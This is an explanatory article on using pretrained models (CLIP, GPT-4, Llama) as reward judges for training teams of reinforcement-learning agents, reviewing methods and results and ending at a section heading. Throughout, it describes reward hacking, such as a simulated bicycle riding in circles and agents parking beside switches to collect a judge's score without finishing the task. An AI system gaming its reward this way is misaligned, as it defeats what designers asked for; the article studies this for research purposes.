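# Reward shaping from pretrained model judgements in multi-agent learning, and how agents exploit it

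## What is reward shaping, and why ask a pretrained model to do it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the one that defines success, so that the agent gets some feedback before it first succeeds. For decades people wrote these extra rewards by hand. More recently, researchers have taken them from pretrained models, which are large neural networks that have learned from huge collections of text or captioned images and can estimate how well a situation fits a description in plain English. This is appealing for teams of agents, because success is rare and it is hard to tell which agent brought it about. But agents learn whatever raises their reward, and a team can get a high score from a model without doing what the designer wanted.

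### Two agents, two switches

Suppose two agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid room with a locked door. Two of the corners have switches, one for each agent, and the door opens only if both agents stand on their own switches at once.

The state is everything that matters about the situation at one time step, which in this room means where the two agents are and whether the door is open. At each step, an agent chooses an action, which is either to move in one of four directions or to wait. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The task reward, which defines success, is 1 at the step when the door opens and 0 at every other step. The episode ends once the door is open.

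An agent is trained to get a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define the return from time t in the usual way as R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + ..., where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting gives agents a reason to act sooner. With γ = 0.99, opening a door ten steps later than necessary multiplies the value of the reward by about 0.90, and opening it a hundred steps later multiplies it by about 0.37.

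This set-up is a Markov decision process when there is one agent. With several agents, the standard model is a Markov game, in which each agent receives a reward and the next state depends on what all of them do. In a cooperative task, the designer usually gives all the agents a shared team reward, so both agents receive 1 when the door opens.

### Why a rare team reward teaches slowly

The task reward in this room is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, explain why this makes learning hard for a single agent. All unsuccessful attempts have the same return, so nothing guides the search until the agent reaches the goal by luck. After that, it still has to work out which of its many actions mattered.

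Succeeding by luck is much rarer with a second agent. An untrained agent moving at random is on its own switch about one step in 25. Two such agents are both on their switches about one step in 625, and three agents with three switches would all be on theirs about one step in 15,625. An episode in which one agent waits on its switch and the other stops one square short returns 0, the same as an episode in which both walk into a wall.

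Suppose the door does open. One agent had walked to its switch and waited there for forty steps, while the other crossed the room three times and hit its switch by accident. Both receive a reward of 1, so the learning algorithm makes both the waiting and the wandering more likely. Working out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to a result is called credit assignment. With a single agent, credit has to be assigned only across time, but with a team it must also be assigned across agents, and the shared reward carries no information about who did what.

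*The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper by Su, Sun and Yu (2026), lists further difficulties. Every agent's surroundings change as its partners learn, so behaviour that worked early in training may stop working later. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with five actions each have 25 combinations per step, and ten agents have almost ten million. The switch room illustrates another difficulty, because if neither agent ever goes to its switch, neither can gain by going there alone. Both staying away is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, and its return is zero.

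### The usual games and a usual algorithm

A few games recur in research on teams. One is a simplified Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, dish up the soup and deliver it, and both receive 20 points. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the game's five original kitchens for evaluation. The layout of one, Forced Coordination, prevents either cook from serving a dish alone.

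Google Research Football, which Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues introduced in *Google Research Football* (2019), simulates eleven-a-side matches under standard rules and gives a reward of +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. Its first benchmarks had a single learning agent, but *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) describes the simulator's growing use for teams of agents, with the full game as the hardest setting.

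The StarCraft-style tasks come from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). They use only the small-scale combat from the strategy game StarCraft II, and each military unit is controlled by its own learning agent with a limited view. *SMACv2* (2022) describes 14 scenarios, including one in which six units must block a narrow corridor to survive an attack by twenty-four.

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which Yu, Velu and colleagues studied in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), is a common way to train teams in all these settings. Each agent acts on its own observations. During training only, a second network estimates future return, which makes the policy updates less noisy. This network can use information about the whole state.

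### Paying for progress, and the bicycle that rode in circles

A shaping reward is added to the task reward to speed up or steer learning. In the switch room, a designer might give each agent a reward of 0.1 for every step that brings it closer to its switch. The agents then get feedback within their first few moves, and rewarding each agent for its own steps also reduces the credit assignment problem.

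Shaping of this kind is routine. Carroll and colleagues gave their Overcooked agents small rewards for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and lifting the soup out with it, then reduced these rewards steadily to zero during training. Kurach and colleagues divided the opponent's half of the football pitch into ten regions and gave a reward of 0.1 the first time the agent's team held the ball in each. In their tests with a single learning agent, only runs with this extra reward and 500 million training steps achieved a positive goal difference against the hardest built-in opponent, though one of the three algorithms they tried did about as well without the extra reward. Yu and colleagues used shaping to train a team of agents, and reported that MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts at a three-against-one football drill, using a shaped reward summed over the agents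 and shared among them.

An early warning about reward shaping comes from a single-agent experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

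Klassen's slides illustrate the mistake with a numerical example. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer, hoping to speed things up, adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more points than it could by reaching the goal.

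The switch room has the same flaw. An agent can earn 0.1 every second step by repeatedly stepping off its switch and back on. With γ = 0.99, doing this indefinitely gives a discounted return of about 5, whereas the door gives a reward of 1, once. Even if the partner stays on its own switch the whole time, the team has little reason to finish the task.

One remedy, used by Kurach and colleagues, is to reward a team for each region of the pitch only once per episode, so it can't collect the same reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer uses a potential function to score how promising each state is, and the shaping reward is the change in that score between successive states. An agent that rides away from the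 goal therefore loses the reward it gained by riding towards it.

### Why a pretrained model looks like a cheap substitute

All of these rewards needed somebody who understood the task. A person had to know that a dish is useful in Overcooked once soup is cooking, and decide that ball position was a reasonable proxy for progress in football. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier designers had used quantities like the distance between ball and goal, or a StarCraft unit's remaining health. It's much less clear how to write a formula for harder goals, such as keeping a sensible formation or moving into space to receive a pass.

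However, people can describe those things in a sentence, and pretrained models can process sentences. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A vision-language model also processes pictures. One widely used example, CLIP, learns from image–text pairs to produce similar numerical codes for a picture and its caption. Because their training data cover so much of ordinary life, these models have general knowledge about kitchens, doors and football that a designer would otherwise have to write into the reward piece by piece.

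A pretrained model is a judge when researchers use its assessment of states or behaviour in training. The judge score is the number they obtain from it for a state, a transition between states or a whole episode. In the switch room, a vision-language model might receive a picture of the room and the description "both agents are standing on their switches", and the designer would derive a score between 0 and 1 from its output.

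Using a pretrained model mostly saves human labour. Su and colleagues, who argue that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete, estimate that one call to GPT-4 costs 0.01 to 0.10 US dollars and takes one to ten seconds. Yu and colleagues trained most of their football teams for 25 million steps. At the low end of both ranges, one call per step would cost $250,000 and take more than nine months if the calls ran one after another. Designers therefore try to call a large model less often, or use a smaller one, as Müller and Kudenko did.

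Su and colleagues note that a plain-language instruction such as "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models may turn it into quite different rewards. They also concede that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited. The successes they cite come mainly from single robots, so their case for teams is still an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

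### Three uses of a judge

The damage a mistaken judge can cause depends on how the designer uses its score. Suppose the judge in the switch room gives 0.8 whenever the agents stand right next to their switches. This is a false positive, a high score for a state or behaviour that does not meet the task description.

A designer can replace the task reward with the judge score, which is tempting when there is no direct way to measure success. The judge score is then the agents' only reward. Two agents parked beside their switches receive 0.8 at every step, for a discounted return of 80 at γ = 0.99. Opening the door ends the episode, so it would lower their return. Müller and Kudenko observe that a learned reward that replaces the task reward has to match the real task closely.

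The designer can instead keep the task reward and add the judge score, usually multiplied by a small weight. The door still gives a reward of 1, but with a weight of 0.1 the parked agents collect 0.08 per step, or 8 in all, so parking still gives more reward. A small enough weight would make the door more rewarding than parking in this room, but the designer has to find that weight without knowing in advance which mistakes the judge will make.

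Using the judge score as a potential function is more cautious. The agents receive the task reward plus the discounted change in score from one state to the next, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so they gain reward when they walk up to the switches and nothing more for staying there. Müller and Kudenko used this method to train a single simulated agent on tasks such as opening a drawer. They argue that a poor judge will then speed up learning less but won't make the final policy worse. Ma and colleagues applied the same idea to football teams, using CLIP to score how well an image of the match fits an instruction about cooperative attack.

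### What counts as proxy exploitation

Proxy exploitation means raising the judge score or the shaping reward without producing the intended behaviour. Most papers call it reward hacking. The term does not imply that the agent intends to cheat. The training algorithm makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely, and the circling bicycle was a correct solution to the problem as its designers had specified it.

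Exploitation is easy to confuse with ordinary failure, because the door stays shut in both cases. Telling them apart requires recording the judge score or shaping reward separately from the task reward. If the agents are still bumping into walls after a million steps and both numbers are flat, learning has failed. If both numbers climb, but late, learning was slow. If the judge score climbs to 0.8 and stays there while the door never opens, the agents have learned to satisfy the judge. Neither a low success rate nor a high judge score is therefore evidence of exploitation on its own.

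Not every odd strategy exploits the reward, either. Ma and colleagues show football teams, trained with MAPPO and a related algorithm, whose players off the ball form no sensible formation and offer their teammate no useful pass, even though such algorithms can earn high rewards in the game. Kurach and colleagues found that single agents used an action for switching between players to hand control back to the simulator's built-in bot, and they removed the action. The designers had not hoped for either behaviour, but any goals that resulted were real, and the task reward counted them correctly.

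## How does a model's judgement become a reward?

A pretrained model outputs text, or a list of numbers that encodes a picture or a sentence, so the designer needs a procedure for turning that output into a judge score. Researchers mainly use four procedures: measuring how similar a picture of the state is to a description of the goal, asking the model which of two states is better, asking it to rate a single state or episode, and having it write a program that computes the reward. Researchers tested these procedures by training single agents, so the success rates may not hold for teams.

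### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP's numerical codes are vectors, which are lists of numbers of fixed length. One neural network produces the vectors for images and another those for text, and the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this property as a reward. If v is the vector for a picture of state s, and g is the vector for a sentence describing the goal, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

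R(s) = (v · g) / (‖v‖ ‖g‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if g = (3, 4), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 for v = (4, 3) and 15/25 = 0.6 for v = (5, 0). CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The text network runs only once, because the goal doesn't change. The image network has to run on every state the agent visits, which is practical because CLIP is small and can process stored pictures in batches.

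Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with one-sentence goals such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It reached 100% success on five of the eight poses they tried, including kneeling and doing the splits, and 64% on putting its hands on its hips. It never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the authors judged success, which required the humanoid to hold the pose for at least half of the time steps.

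The cosine measures how closely a picture matches a sentence overall. It does not measure how far away the goal is or how likely the agent is to reach it, and no particular value means the task is complete. It also depends on features that have nothing to do with the task. In a standard benchmark where a car has to climb a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues could not train an agent on the usual plain graphics, but they succeeded after they drew the hill and the car more realistically.

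They also tried to remove irrelevant features by writing a second sentence for the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot". The line through the two text vectors then represents the change from neutral to goal, and they shifted the picture's vector towards that line. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the adjusted reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj(v) + (1 − α)v − g‖²

where proj(v) is the point on the line nearest to v. Setting α = 0 gives back the plain cosine, and α = 1 ignores everything except the position along the line. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

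More recent work on robot arms suggests that CLIP's vectors retain a good deal of irrelevant information. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took pictures of five tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm exercises, with the camera in three positions. CLIP's vectors grouped the pictures by camera position rather than by task. During a correct run of the button-pressing task, the similarity score often fell as the arm got closer to the button. In the switch room, a picture of success would look almost identical to one with an agent a single square short, so the cosine would probably barely differ between them, even though the task reward depends on that difference.

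### Choosing the better of two states

Judging which of two pictures is closer to a goal is often easier than scoring either one. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses such comparisons to train an agent. The agent explores and stores pictures of what happens. Every few thousand steps, the program draws random pairs of these pictures and sends them to a vision-language model with a description of the goal. The model first writes a comparison of the two pictures. It then receives that comparison in a second query and returns a label: 0 if the first picture is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. A much smaller network, the scoring model, learns from these labels to score individual pictures, and its score is the agent's reward.

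The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the judge prefers state A to state B, if their scores are r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A shows both agents on their switches and B shows only one of them there. The scoring model starts with r(A) = 0.5 and r(B) = 0, so the predicted probability P that the judge prefers A is 0.62. The judge prefers A in nine of ten comparisons. Training changes the scores to make those ten answers as probable as possible, which means maximising 9 ln P + ln(1 − P). The maximum is at P = 0.9, which requires a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, between the two scores.

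The gap shrinks as the judge contradicts itself more often. If it prefers A in seven out of ten comparisons, the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If it prefers A in five out of ten, the gap is zero, and the agents get no extra reward for getting the second agent onto its switch. Contradictions can also involve several states. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same score.

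If one option wins all ten comparisons, a larger gap between the two scores always fits slightly better, so something else has to limit the gap. In Wang and colleagues' method, the scoring model can only output values between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2.

The size of the gap therefore reflects how consistent the judge's answers are, rather than how much progress separates the two states. A small difference that the judge always detects can produce a larger gap than an important one that it sometimes misses. Consistent mistakes are worse because the fit doesn't reveal them. A judge that wrongly prefers B nine times out of ten produces a gap of −2.2, which looks as reliable as the correct one.

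The treatment of ties also affects the reward. Suppose the judge picks A six times and returns a tie four times. Wang and colleagues discard ties, so the scoring model is trained on six unanimous votes. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, count each tie as half a vote for either side, which makes the result eight to two and the gap about 1.4.

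Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if the designer uses the scores directly as rewards, the extra 5 gives the agents a strong reason to keep the episode going and leave the door shut.

This method needs far fewer than one query per step. For a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, Wang and colleagues requested 40 labels every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 labels. At two queries per label and Su and colleagues' estimate of one to ten cents per GPT-4 call, 20,000 labels would cost between $400 and $4,000. For folding a cloth, limited access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, kept Wang and colleagues to 500 labels. With fewer queries, however, the judge never evaluates most of the states, and the scoring model has to extrapolate.

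Collecting the model's preferences throughout training therefore helps. Klissarov and colleagues tested this in NetHack, a dungeon game, with a reward meant to encourage exploration. When they collected all the preferences in advance, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's policy kept changing. Scoring each observation on its own did about as badly. Whether a corridor is worth exploring depends on whether the agent has already been there, and a single observation may not show this.

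Wang and colleagues' method did better than CLIP similarity on all seven of their single-agent tasks, and on six it did at least as well as training on preferences computed from the true reward. Their judges, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, are now old, so when they were accurate matters more than their exact accuracy. Their labels were most often correct when one picture showed much more progress than the other, and least often when the two were similar. This is a problem for potential-based shaping because successive states usually look alike. Müller and Kudenko still fit their potential function to preference labels of this kind from a smaller model.

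### Rating a state or an episode

The designer can also ask the judge for a numerical rating. For comparison, Wang and colleagues had the judge rate each picture from 0 to 1 and trained a network to reproduce the ratings. On the drawer task, the network's output stayed at zero throughout, probably because most of the ratings were zero. If a closed drawer and a slightly open one get the same rating, the agent gets no extra reward for starting to open the drawer, so it has no signal to learn from.

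*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), however, reports that absolute ratings made better use of the judge than comparisons did, in tests that included real robots. A rating carries information about the overall level of performance, which a comparison lacks. How well ratings work seems to depend on the scale and on how the designer fits a reward to the judge's answers.

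The largest test of ratings comes from robotics. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had models watch a video of a whole episode and grade the final result from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose this scale after finding, in three simulated tasks, that agents learned faster from learned progress grades than from learned verdicts of success or failure.

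Most recordings of robots show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create examples of failure. They paired some videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. People then checked every example in the test set, which has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot.

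Lee and colleagues tested 22 models and found none consistently accurate. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 grades on average, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. RoboReward 8B, a fairly small open model that they had trained on 45,000 graded episodes, did best, with an average error of 0.67 grades.

These averages do not measure how often a model gives the wrong grade. Grades are whole numbers, so each mistake is between 1 and 4 grades. GPT-5's average could come from one-grade mistakes on 81% of episodes, four-grade mistakes on 20%, or anything in between. The averages also treat grades that are too high the same as grades that are too low, although only the former are false positives that an agent could learn to produce. Accuracy also varies a lot between datasets. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one collection of robot videos and 1.37 on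 another. The figures describe only models from 2025 or earlier.

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different reward sources and counted its successes in 20 attempts at each task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
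| Human | 75% | 90% |

On the test set, the two models' average errors differed by only a quarter of a grade, yet the resulting policies were very different. Twenty attempts is a small sample, so chance could explain some of the remaining gap between RoboReward and the human. But more accurate reward models also led to better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83.

Grading a whole episode takes only one query, but the grade contains no information about when progress happened or, in a team, which agent was responsible, so most of the credit assignment problem remains.

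In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) get a score for every step instead. Their model only assesses the progress an agent has already made, so the name is a little misleading, because a world model normally predicts what will happen next. The model, acting as judge, receives the goal, a record of what the agent has seen and done, and a list of milestones, which Zhao and colleagues prepare once per task from a successful example. It picks the most advanced milestone that the agent has matched, and that milestone's value, between 0 and 1, is the potential Φ.

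In the switch room, the milestones might be "one agent is on its switch", worth 0.5, and "the door is open", worth 1. With γ = 0.99, getting the first agent onto its switch earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Waiting there gives a reward of −0.005 per step, and stepping off gives −0.5. The list gives the judge a fixed scale, but progress between two milestones earns nothing.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models in two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of school science. When asked which of two situations showed more progress, the models were right 93% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked the right milestone 75% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. The researchers had removed nearly tied pairs from the household tasks, which made the comparisons somewhat easier.

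They then trained single language-model agents with one of these judges, and success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with training on the final outcome alone. Success rates also improved in the science tasks, even though this judge had picked the wrong milestone 30% of the time there. However, Zhao and colleagues discount later progress more steeply than standard potential-based shaping does, and they acknowledge that their method therefore loses the usual guarantee of potential-based shaping.

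### Writing the reward as a program

A language model can also write the reward instead of assessing states. Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, are the best-known systems of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe them as prompting a language model to write Python code that computes the reward, usually with access to the code of the environment. For the switch room, the reward program might be this:

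```
on_switch = sum(a.position == a.switch for a in agents)
reward = 0.1 * on_switch
```

The model reads a description of the task and the names of the variables, and it doesn't need to see the agents act. It runs once to write the program, which then computes the reward at every step using very little compute. A designer can show the model the training results and ask for a revision, but each revision requires another training run.

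A reward program makes no perception errors, because it reads the agents' exact positions. People can also inspect it much more easily than a neural network's score. But it can still reward the wrong behaviour, as the program above does by giving agents more reward for parking on a switch than for opening the door.

A reward program cannot capture anything that the environment's variables do not express. Wang and colleagues give the example of folding cloth, where the program would have to track many points on the fabric, and the relevant points change from one fold to the next.

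Klissarov and colleagues measured how much these programs depend on outside information. On Meta-World tasks, reward programs that GPT-4o wrote from images led to a success rate of 0%, which rose to 79% when the prompt included an expert demonstration. When the programs could read the robot's own position measurements, the rate was 5%, which rose to 76% with added background knowledge about how the environment works. PaliGemma, a much smaller model, reached 72% by comparing images, without any of this help. Newer models probably write better programs than GPT-4o did in 2024, but they would still need variables that describe the task.

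### The four methods compared

Klissarov and colleagues also compared all four methods. They trained single agents to use web pages, play Wordle and NetHack, and control the Meta-World robot arm. The agents received only the reward derived from the model and no task reward.

Learning from pairwise preferences was the only method that produced useful rewards in all four settings. Direct ratings did nearly as well on the web pages, where episodes are short, but fell far behind in NetHack. Reward programs did well only where suitable variables were available. Similarity scores did worst overall.

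The comparison between preferences and ratings is the most informative because both used the same judges, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. The comparison with similarity scores is less fair. In the text-based settings, those scores came from a small sentence encoder that contained far less knowledge than Llama 3, so part of the difference in results comes from the models rather than the methods.

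Preferences seem to have worked partly because they rewarded progress towards the goal. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, the fitted score rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. With this score as its reward, the agent learned in a fraction of the steps it needed when rewarded only for reaching the goal. Across the four settings, agents trained on preferences averaged 90, about as well as the 86 averaged by agents trained on human-designed rewards.

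But that average depends on some extra training for the judge. On one robot task, sweeping a cube into a hole, PaliGemma's preferences at first led to a success rate of only 15%. The rate rose considerably after Klissarov and colleagues trained PaliGemma further on about 100 captioned pictures of the task.

Judges also rely on the usual conventions of a task. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the judge's preferences had little to do with good play until hints about the new rules were added to the prompt. The designer of the switch room would likewise have to state in the prompt that the door opens only when both agents are on their switches at once.

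## How have such rewards been used to train teams?

When training a team, a designer can have the pretrained model score the team as a whole, so that every agent receives the same shaping reward, or score each agent separately. Researchers have tried both, in simulated football, grid worlds, kitchens and StarCraft-style battles.

### Scoring a football match from a diagram

Ma and colleagues' football system, V-GEPF (vision-based generic potential function), trains all eleven players of a team against eleven that the simulator controls. Episodes last up to 3,000 steps, and the task reward is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise.

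The players act on a list of 115 numbers describing the match. CLIP needs an image, so the system draws a tactical diagram at every step. Blue and red circles represent the two teams, and a black circle the ball. Lines connect players in the same row of a formation, and an outline encloses the area each team covers. The potential Φ(s) is CLIP's similarity score between the diagram and an instruction, such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack."

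Each player receives the task reward plus ρ times the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ = 0.995 and ρ = 0.5. Suppose a good pass raises the potential Φ from 0.25 to 0.27. The shaping reward is then 0.995 × 0.27 − 0.25, or about 0.019. Every player receives half of that, about 0.009, including players who were moving in the wrong direction.

The weight ρ needed tuning. Against the harder of two built-in opponents, ρ = 1 led to a low win rate, which Ma and colleagues attributed to the shaping reward outweighing the reward for goals. With ρ = 0.1, the guidance was too weak, and the team ended up performing worse than the one trained with ρ = 0.5.

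Because football involves more than attacking, Ma and colleagues wrote seven instructions, covering overall advantage, ball position, formation, dribbling, attack, defence and passing. A second, larger vision-language model chooses among them every 50 epochs. An epoch is one round of data collection, in which 32 copies of the simulator each run for 3,000 steps, and training lasts 300 epochs, or about 28 million steps. The larger model therefore runs only a few times, while CLIP scores every state. For each choice, the larger model receives a video replay of the latest episode, some training records and the history of the potential under the current instruction. Ma and colleagues also prompt it to try not to repeat that instruction. In one run, it chose attack, defence, dribbling, attack, formation and dribbling, in that order.

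Ma and colleagues compared V-GEPF with MAPPO, which it builds on, and with two related algorithms, IPPO and HAPPO. They also compared it with a potential function based on "expected threat", an estimate of how likely possession in a given part of the pitch is to lead to a goal within the next few actions. They calculated expected threat from matches at the 2018 World Cup. This last comparison is the most informative, because the expected-threat method also uses potential-based shaping but doesn't need a pretrained model.

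V-GEPF finished with the highest win rate against the easier opponent, though every rival except IPPO learned faster. Against the harder one, it finished well ahead, while MAPPO, HAPPO and the expected-threat version stopped improving after about 15 million steps. In those three teams, one player dribbled towards goal with little help from the rest. Ma and colleagues show the win rates only as curves, without final figures, so it is difficult to say how large the advantage was. V-GEPF also beat MAPPO in a simpler drill with four learning players, but those curves come from a single random seed, meaning one set of random starting conditions.

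V-GEPF was meant to make teams play sensibly, and a higher win rate doesn't show that they do. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured passes, shots, possession, goals, and the success rates of passes and shots. V-GEPF did better than MAPPO on all six measures. None of them depends on CLIP, so they are an independent check on its judgements. However, a team that wins more will usually also shoot more, score more and keep the ball longer. Nobody watched the matches and rated how human the play looked.

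They also trained teams with one fixed instruction. Teams told to attack took many shots and had a high shot success rate, as one would expect, while teams told to dribble made many accurate passes. Ma and colleagues attribute the accurate passing to good dribbling, which prevents interceptions, but CLIP may also have been responding to some feature of the diagram that changes with passing. Teams with changing instructions played a more balanced game than those with a fixed one. Changing the instruction at random might have had the same effect, so this result doesn't show that the larger model chose well.

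### A separate score for each agent

V-GEPF gives feedback more often, but because all eleven players receive the same shaping reward, it doesn't show which player earned it. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCA (LLM-guided credit assignment), which uses a language model to work this out.

The switch room shows why a single ranking for the team isn't enough. If agent A steps onto its switch just as agent B steps off its own, the number of agents on their switches stays at one. A judge that compares the two states as a whole therefore has no basis for preferring either. If it picks each half the time, the fitted scores are equal, so the reward neither credits A's helpful move nor penalises B's harmful one. If it picks the later state more often, B is rewarded for leaving its switch.

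LCA instead asks for a ranking from each agent's point of view. The prompt labels one agent "ego" and the others "teammate", and asks whether the ego agent's action helped the team. From A's point of view the later state is better, and from B's point of view the earlier one is. A scoring network learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward for agent i is

r_i = σ_i(o_i′) − σ_i(o_i)

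where o_i describes the state from agent i's point of view and σ_i is the learned score. If the judge gives the correct answer nine times out of ten for each agent, A receives about +2.2 and B about −2.2. Agents with the same role can share one network, because the labels show which of them it is scoring. The formula has no discount factor, and an agent that stays still always receives 0, so the rewards depart from standard potential-based shaping in ways that affect its guarantee.

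The judge also needs a description of the task. Lin and colleagues run the team until it finishes the task by chance, and record the few states where the team reward was not zero. They then give the judge descriptions of those states, in order, to show which steps matter and what to avoid.

#### Why the judge assumes a perfect partner

In Two-Switch, one of the three tasks Lin and colleagues used, two agents have to trigger two switches to unlock a door, and then at least one of them has to reach a goal behind it. Unlike in the switch room above, the agents don't have to trigger the switches at the same moment, and either agent can use either switch. A sensible agent would go to the switch its partner wasn't heading for. But if the partner keeps changing direction, the agent has to keep changing too, and neither makes progress. An agent might also learn to trigger both switches itself because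 its partner does nothing.

Lin and colleagues therefore tell the judge to assume that the teammate "will take the best action for the team at this step". The judge then assesses the ego agent's choice regardless of what the teammate actually does. An agent that walks towards the free switch is rewarded even if its partner is hesitating. This also makes the reward more stable while the partner is still learning. However, the assumption is false for most of training. The judge gives no credit for making up for a partner's mistakes, although a team with an unreliable member might need that.

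In the second task, Victim-Rubble, a green agent heals victims and an orange agent clears rubble. Two pieces of rubble block the way to one victim, while another piece blocks nothing. The orange agent should clear the blocked passage first, and the green agent should start with the victim it can already reach. The prompt states which piece of rubble blocks which passage, and that the green agent goes first to victims with a clear path. This is a good part of the solution, so the designer has moved some of the work from writing the reward to writing the prompt.

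#### How well it worked

The third task, Pistonball, has five pistons in a row that move up and down to roll a ball from right to left. Lin and colleagues collected all the rankings before training the agents, using 4,400 pairs of states for Two-Switch, 1,000 for Pistonball and 2,000 for each of the two agents in Victim-Rubble. They tried GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 as judges, running the larger Llama in compressed form. For comparison, they ranked the states with a hand-written rule.

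With one query per pair, agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings reached the best possible return in Two-Switch within 250,000 training steps. Learning was slower with the larger Llama model, and the smaller one produced no useful policy. In Victim-Rubble, all three judges led to the best possible return. GPT-4o's rankings worked slightly better than the hand-written rule, which always sent the orange agent to the blocked passage first, even when that agent was next to another piece of rubble. In Pistonball, both Llama models worked well, but learning was slower with GPT-4o because it had trouble with the physics. A judge's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how useful its rankings will be in a particular task.

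LCA learned faster than MAPPO with the team reward, MAPPO with additional hand-written individual rewards, and two algorithms, QMIX and VDN, that learn to divide the team's expected return among the agents. But Lin and colleagues ended the comparison early. They report that QMIX and VDN learned much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, more than LCA needed. Their results are better evidence of how fast each method learns than of the best return it can reach.

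Repeating the queries helped when the judge was unreliable. With two queries per pair, the larger Llama model's rankings also led to the best possible return in Two-Switch. Lin and colleagues then simulated worse judges by randomly reversing some of the hand-written rankings. Training failed in Two-Switch with one set of rankings that was 70% correct. Four such sets produced some useful policies, and four sets that were 80% correct led to the best possible return. Independent mistakes like these tend to cancel out, but a real judge may make the same mistake every time.

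Lin and colleagues did not train a team with LCA's language model and one joint ranking, so although their argument about cancellation is convincing in theory, they have not isolated the effect of cancellation. LCA also used a different learning algorithm (IPPO) from the baselines, and each learning curve averages only three runs.

In a sample episode of Victim-Rubble, the green agent received negative rewards when its partner made important progress and it did nothing special itself. This suggests that the individual scores don't measure individual contributions exactly. Lin and colleagues see the negative rewards as a useful push against laziness. However, an agent's credit should depend on what it did, and sometimes the right action is unremarkable.

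### Choosing reward programs by how much soup they produce

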